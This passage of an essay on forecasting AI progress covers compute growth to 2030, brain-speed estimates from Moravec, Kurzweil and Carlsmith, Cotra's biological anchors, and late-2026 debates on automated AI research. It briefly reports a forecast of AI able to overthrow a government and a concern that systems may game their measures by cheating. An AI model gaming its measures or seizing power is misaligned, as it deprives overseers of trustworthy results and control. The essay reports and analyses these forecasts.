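One reason to expect an earlier slowdown is that training compute grows twice as fast each year as sales of AI computing power, so the largest runs take a growing share of the supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025. Using all of it would give them a one-time increase of 3 to 5 times, which is at most a year's growth at the current rate. Longer training runs, the other main way to keep growing without more chips, may also reach their limit after 2027.

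*AI in 2030* lists events that could break the trend, including a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy. The loss of investor confidence may be the most serious, because most of the recent growth depends on investors' money, and they can withdraw it faster than a factory can open or close.

The technical part of the forecast is more certain. A new process takes at least five years to reach high volume, so almost all chips made in 2030 will use processes TSMC has already announced. Those processes offer perhaps 30 percent more density than N2. If computing power grows tenfold or hundredfold by then, most of the growth will have to come from more chips and better designs. Total computing power will very likely keep growing fast until 2030, but I don't expect training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for that long.

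### Can AI design better chips?

AI could change this forecast by doing some of the research. *AI in 2030* names large-scale automation of research and development as another possible cause of a break in the trend, in this case upwards. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research effort must double every ten years to keep progress steady, and AI could add far more effort than that.

However, effort alone does not make a new process arrive much sooner. Suppose that design and analysis take half of a six-year development, and building factories and testing wafers take the other half. If AI made the first half ten times as fast, development would take 3.3 years instead of 6. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast AI would only halve the time. A process begun this way in 2027 would reach high volume in 2030 at the earliest, too late to have much effect on the total by then.

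AI can help sooner with designing chips for existing manufacturing processes. Chips designed for a single application use far less energy than general-purpose chips, but high design costs have kept most applications from having their own. Cheaper design would make such chips worthwhile for many more applications.

Computers still seem able to gain a lot from being better suited to their work. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 is larger than the combined density gains of N2, A14 and A13.

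## Forecasts of machine intelligence based on hardware

Since the 1970s, some researchers have used the growth of hardware to predict when machines will match human intelligence. They estimate how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extend the trend in computer speed to find the date when computers will reach that number. They assume that human-level ability will arrive at about the same time as the hardware.

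If the brain performs B operations a second, a computer performs C, and computer speed doubles every T years, the computer catches up in

T × log₂(B / C) years.

Any of these three inputs can be wrong, and so can the assumption that ability follows hardware.

### Estimates of the brain's speed

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explains, it picks out edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

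1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which puts the whole brain at 10^14.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, and a different one would have supported a different estimate. From a first experiment with Stockfish, Hippke estimated that playing at Kasparov's level took only 68 million instructions a second. By Moravec's reasoning, the whole brain would then perform only 2 billion instructions a second, about twice the figure for the retina. Even if Hippke's number is ten times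 too low, chess results depend too much on the program to measure a brain.

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how the estimate also rose over time. In the 1970s, a comparison of switching in brains and computers gave 10^12 operations a second. In the 1980s, Moravec scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13, which a $10,000 computer would reach by 2020 or 2030. Scaling by volume then gave 10^14, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. By that time the target was a $1,000 computer, so the forecast required a hundred times more computing per dollar. The date stayed at about 2030 because new data had shown computing getting cheaper faster than before.

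Gordon Bell, a leading designer of minicomputers, cited a higher estimate in 1997, about 10^15 operations a second with ten terabytes of memory. He expected the computers of 2047 to be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997 (doubling every 3 years), and 10 billion times as powerful if growth continued at 60 percent a year (doubling every 1.5 years). Bell also noted that algorithms often improve as fast as hardware, in which case a goal is reached in half the time expected from hardware alone.

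In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and $1,000 computers to reach it around 2023. He also expected $1,000 to buy as much computing as all human brains together by 2049. He assumed that the doubling time would keep getting shorter and that computers would do the brain's type of calculation at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary arithmetic. The second assumption alone brings the dates forward by about six years.

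*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's later book, halves the brain estimate to 10^16 but keeps 2023 as the date. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book also predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass a Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation.

### Carlsmith's range

The most careful estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

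Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on counting the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Kurzweil had assumed a similar number of connections but 200 calculations a second at each, hundreds of times these firing rates.

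Estimates based on the retina span a much wider range. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, since it also anticipates motion and adapts to different light levels. Neural networks that predict its output suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times the retina, depending on whether one scales up by mass, neurons, synapses or energy, which gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that the estimate from counting signals is too low, because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

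Landauer's limit sets a rough ceiling on how many operations the brain can perform. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3.0 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation needs at least one erasure, the brain can perform no more than about 7 × 10^21 operations a second.

All these methods estimate how much computing would be enough for machine intelligence, but the minimum could be far lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need fewer.

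| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Year the TOP500 leader passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | switching | 10^12 | 1997 |
| Moravec, 1980s | retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 | 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 2005 |
| Bell, 1997 | figure cited from another author | 10^15 | 2008 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | connections between neurons | 2 × 10^16 | 2013 |
| Carlsmith, 2020, top of main range | signals across synapses | 10^17 | 2018 |

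### How an error moves the date

Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by only a few years. A thousandfold error is almost exactly ten doublings, so it would move the date by ten times the doubling time.

| Doubling time in years | Shift from a thousandfold error, in years | Shift across Carlsmith's main range, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 |
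| 1.5 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 27 |
| 3.7 | 37 | 49 |

The first row is the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, and the last is Coyle and Hampton's figure for the cost of computing on GPUs after 2015. At the usual doubling times of one and a half to two years, a thousandfold error moves the forecast date by 15 to 20 years. That shift is small for such a large error, but it can move a forecast from 2025 to 2045.

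The argument that errors hardly matter therefore depends on fast growth. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) puts the long-run growth in computing per dollar at tenfold every 5 to 7.7 years, depending on the measure. At that rate, a thousandfold error shifts the forecast by 15 to 23 years. But at the rate for the cheapest hardware between about 2011 and 2017, a tenfold gain would take 10 to 16 years, and the same error would shift the forecast by 30 to 48 years.

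### The hardware arrived before the ability

The forecasts for supercomputers were good. In 1998 Moravec expected the largest machines to be more than powerful enough to match a brain within a decade, and they passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005. IBM's Roadrunner reached Bell's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. Kurzweil's date of 2010 was about three years too early.

Moravec's forecast for cheap computers was much closer than Kurzweil's. Grace (2015), checking prices for AI Impacts, found that a gigaflop/s cost about $3, compared with roughly $1 on Moravec's projected curve, an error of less than two doublings. In 2020 Carlsmith put an Nvidia V100 at about $10,000 for up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought up to 10^13. At one doubling every two years, the recent pace for 16-bit arithmetic, $1,000 would buy Moravec's 10^14 in about 2027 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 in about 2042, nineteen years later than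 Kurzweil forecast. Gaming cards offer more speed per dollar, but even a tenfold improvement would bring these dates forward by less than seven years.

Yet no computer of 2008 could hold a conversation on any subject or write a passable essay. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early language model with broad abilities, appeared in 2020. Its network had 175 billion weights and needed about two operations per weight to produce each token. At peak speed, a petaflop/s machine could have produced nearly 3,000 tokens a second, so the hardware of 2008 was fast enough to run such a model. But training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, which would have occupied the world's fastest computer of 2008, at 10^15 operations a second, for more than three years. LineShine could do it in about 13 hours.

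The method was also missing, since the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, did not appear until 2017. Later growth in hardware made it affordable to train many large networks and find out which designs worked. The brain-speed forecasts did not include the cost of these experiments.

### Cotra's forecast from training compute

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) bases its forecast on the total number of operations needed to train a machine, rather than on the brain's speed. It estimates when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The median estimate was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

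Epoch AI explains that the forecast uses six guesses, called anchors, for the amount of computing that training requires. One is the computing that a human brain does while it matures. At 10^15 operations a second, 30 years of brain activity comes to about 10^24 operations. Another is all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved, which exceeds 10^40 operations. Most of the other anchors lie between these two and assume a neural network of roughly the brain's size. They differ in how long the network has to act before its performance can be judged, from seconds to years. The forecast then projects how fast the training requirement falls as algorithms improve, and how fast the affordable amount of computing rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

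Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as many operations as the 30-year figure. Even at 10^17 operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a human upbringing comes to 10^26 operations, a fifth of that run. Current models can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot do every job a person can, so present methods need more computing than a human upbringing seems to involve.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains why Cotra's forecast now seems about twenty years too late. By 2022 Cotra had moved the date to 2040. The projections of spending and chip prices were close, but the one for algorithms was far too low, at about 30 percent improvement a year, while later data from Epoch AI showed a threefold improvement.

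The low figure came mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. Cotra judged that progress on a broader task would be slower, and admitted spending less time on this input than on any other. Alexander's explanation is that researchers make faster progress at the frontier, where more remains to be discovered, than on an easy task they have already studied thoroughly.

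Growth in "effective compute", which multiplies computing power by the efficiency of algorithms, came out at 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at around twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate, the two growth factors give

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years and 12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years,

or 2042 and 2032 if counted from 2020. The original model allows growth to change over time, so its dates differ from these. When John Crox put the new figures into a later version of it by Tom Davidson, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

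That result agrees with many current forecasts but only weakly confirms them. It assumes that five years of exceptional growth will continue, and the supply of chips and money may not sustain that pace until 2030. The anchors are also still guesses, though effective compute now grows so fast that an error of a factor of 1,000 in the training requirement shifts the date by only three years. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the same error would shift the date by more than six years.

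An early critic who writes as Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to assuming Moore's law would continue. The model turned out to depend more on algorithms and budgets. Computing per dollar grows about 1.49-fold a year and effective compute about 10.7-fold, so cheaper hardware accounts for only about a sixth of the doublings in effective compute (ln 1.49 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.17). Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic, expected researchers to find an entirely new approach before 2050 if the existing one proved slow. They have not needed one so far, although reasoning models came close to being a change of method.

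### Why people expected Go to take a hundred years

Sceptics of machine intelligence have also made large errors. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told a New York Times writer that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The writer recalled Hut's remark in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted.

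Hut's guess was reasonable for the methods of the time. Chess offers about 35 legal moves a turn and Go about 250. Deep Blue looked ahead fourteen half-moves on average. To search as deeply in Go, a program that checked every line would have to examine

(250 / 35)^14, or nearly 10^12,

times as many positions. That takes 40 doublings of speed, or 60 to 80 years. Ideal pruning of bad lines halves the exponent, which still leaves 20 doublings, or 30 to 40 years. Programs of 1997 could not judge a Go position well either, so a deep search would not have been enough.

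Hardware became roughly a thousand to several thousand times as fast in nineteen years, far less than the millionfold speedup that even a pruned search needed. AlphaGo won because its neural networks, trained on human games and then on games against itself, picked out a few promising moves and judged the resulting positions. Forecasters who rely on the hardware trend and assume that software will stay the same predict such advances too late.

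### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argues that in 70 years of AI research the most effective methods have been general ones that can use more computing, above all search and learning. Researchers usually work as though their computing power were fixed, in which case it helps to build in human knowledge of the subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, programs built this way did well at first, but methods that used less human knowledge and more computing later outperformed them.

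If adding expert knowledge to a program helps as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power, but stops the program from improving with faster hardware, simpler programs would catch up after 6.6 doublings of computing power, or 10 to 13 years. Most research projects are shorter than this, so each researcher can have good reason to add knowledge even if the field would do better without it.

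Moravec had used a similar idea to explain why AI made so little progress for decades. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs kept running at around one million instructions a second because research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the computing power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read print, transcribe speech and steer cars over long distances. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, had thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Progress since then mostly supports Moravec's view, though better methods also mattered.

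Language models are the best evidence so far for Sutton's lesson. Their designers build in almost no grammar or facts, and the same type of network also handles images and computer programs. But the lesson doesn't identify which general method will work or how much computing it will need. Many methods benefit too little from extra computing, as Rosetta's tiny gains in protein folding showed, and they are easy to overlook when looking back at the winners. The lesson makes it likely that ability will eventually rise with computing power, but it gives no basis for predicting when.

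### What else could hold AI back

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked together on AI forecasting, have long expected a slower transition. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview, they compare the growth of AI to the Industrial Revolution, which involved more horsepower but also a move to cities and new methods in farming, transport, law and finance. On this view, forecasts based on computing power are mistaken because they count only one of the many changes involved.

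Data is one possible limit on AI progress. A study by Jerry Han of Princeton and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared training texts and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better network designs did. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that this need not slow AI down, because most of the gains came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. This is plausible for pre-training, but filtering and generating text helps less with skills that nobody has written down or whose results take months to appear.

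AI may also be unable to tell whether it is improving at the right thing. Cindy Wu, responding to Patel, objected that much of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't satisfy by cheating. Patel proposed several broad measures, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be hard to cheat, but a system that scored well on them might still do poorly on a long project with no clear measure of success.

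The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that even once AI can do every task that someone can specify, people will still have to do the work in between, which is essential but hard to specify. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and Narayanan finds that they release software only moderately faster. This example is good evidence about the recent past, but weaker evidence about systems that could also take over the hard-to-specify work.

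Physical work is another limit, which Moravec foresaw. He compared advancing computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving, while movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction stood on the highest ground. That order has held up well. In 2026 AI proves major theorems, but Erdil doesn't expect robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed until 2027.

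### Forecasts in November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Patel said he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said this was most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, attributes the change mainly to progress in mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

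Patel argues that AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, which an experiment can show. Persistence and wide reading may be enough to find many such changes. The researcher Sholto Douglas, for example, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already known. Anthropic reports that Claude led more than 26 percent of its research and development work by August, up from under 1 percent in February.

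Others expect even faster change. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if there is no deliberate slowdown. The economist John Quiggin, who is sceptical, republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in October. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away.

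Two weeks after his essay, Patel interviewed Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an explosion in its own research. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

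They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this feedback. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, a doubling of that total makes further research 2^r times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much of it. Each doubling therefore takes

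2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5, the factor is 0.71. If the first doubling took a year, any number of further doublings would fit into the next two and a half years, until some other limit stopped them. With r = 0.7, the factor is 1.23 and progress gradually slows. A small difference in r thus separates an explosion from a slowdown, and nobody can measure it precisely.

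The need for chips to run experiments could slow the process even if r is above one. Erdil describes the fast scenario as about ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if steps that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish, take no more than 5 percent of research time today. Companies could run smaller experiments or choose them better, but that limit would be hard to meet in a field that learns so much from large training runs. Erdil's doubts about an explosion before 2029 therefore seem reasonable, although a much smaller speed-up would still bring his median date of 2040 closer.

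Patel imagines AI researchers compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. Training compute grew about 10,000-fold over that period but grows only fivefold in a single year. Better software would have to make up the remaining factor of 2,000 and also repeat six years of ordinary algorithmic progress. New chips could contribute very little in that time, so the forecast depends on the chips companies already have and how much more the AI researchers can get out of them.

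Erdil's median is 2040, fourteen years after 2026. If performance per dollar kept growing 1.49-fold a year over that period, a dollar would buy about 270 times as much computing in 2040 as in 2026. At 1.2-fold a year, it would buy only 13 times as much.
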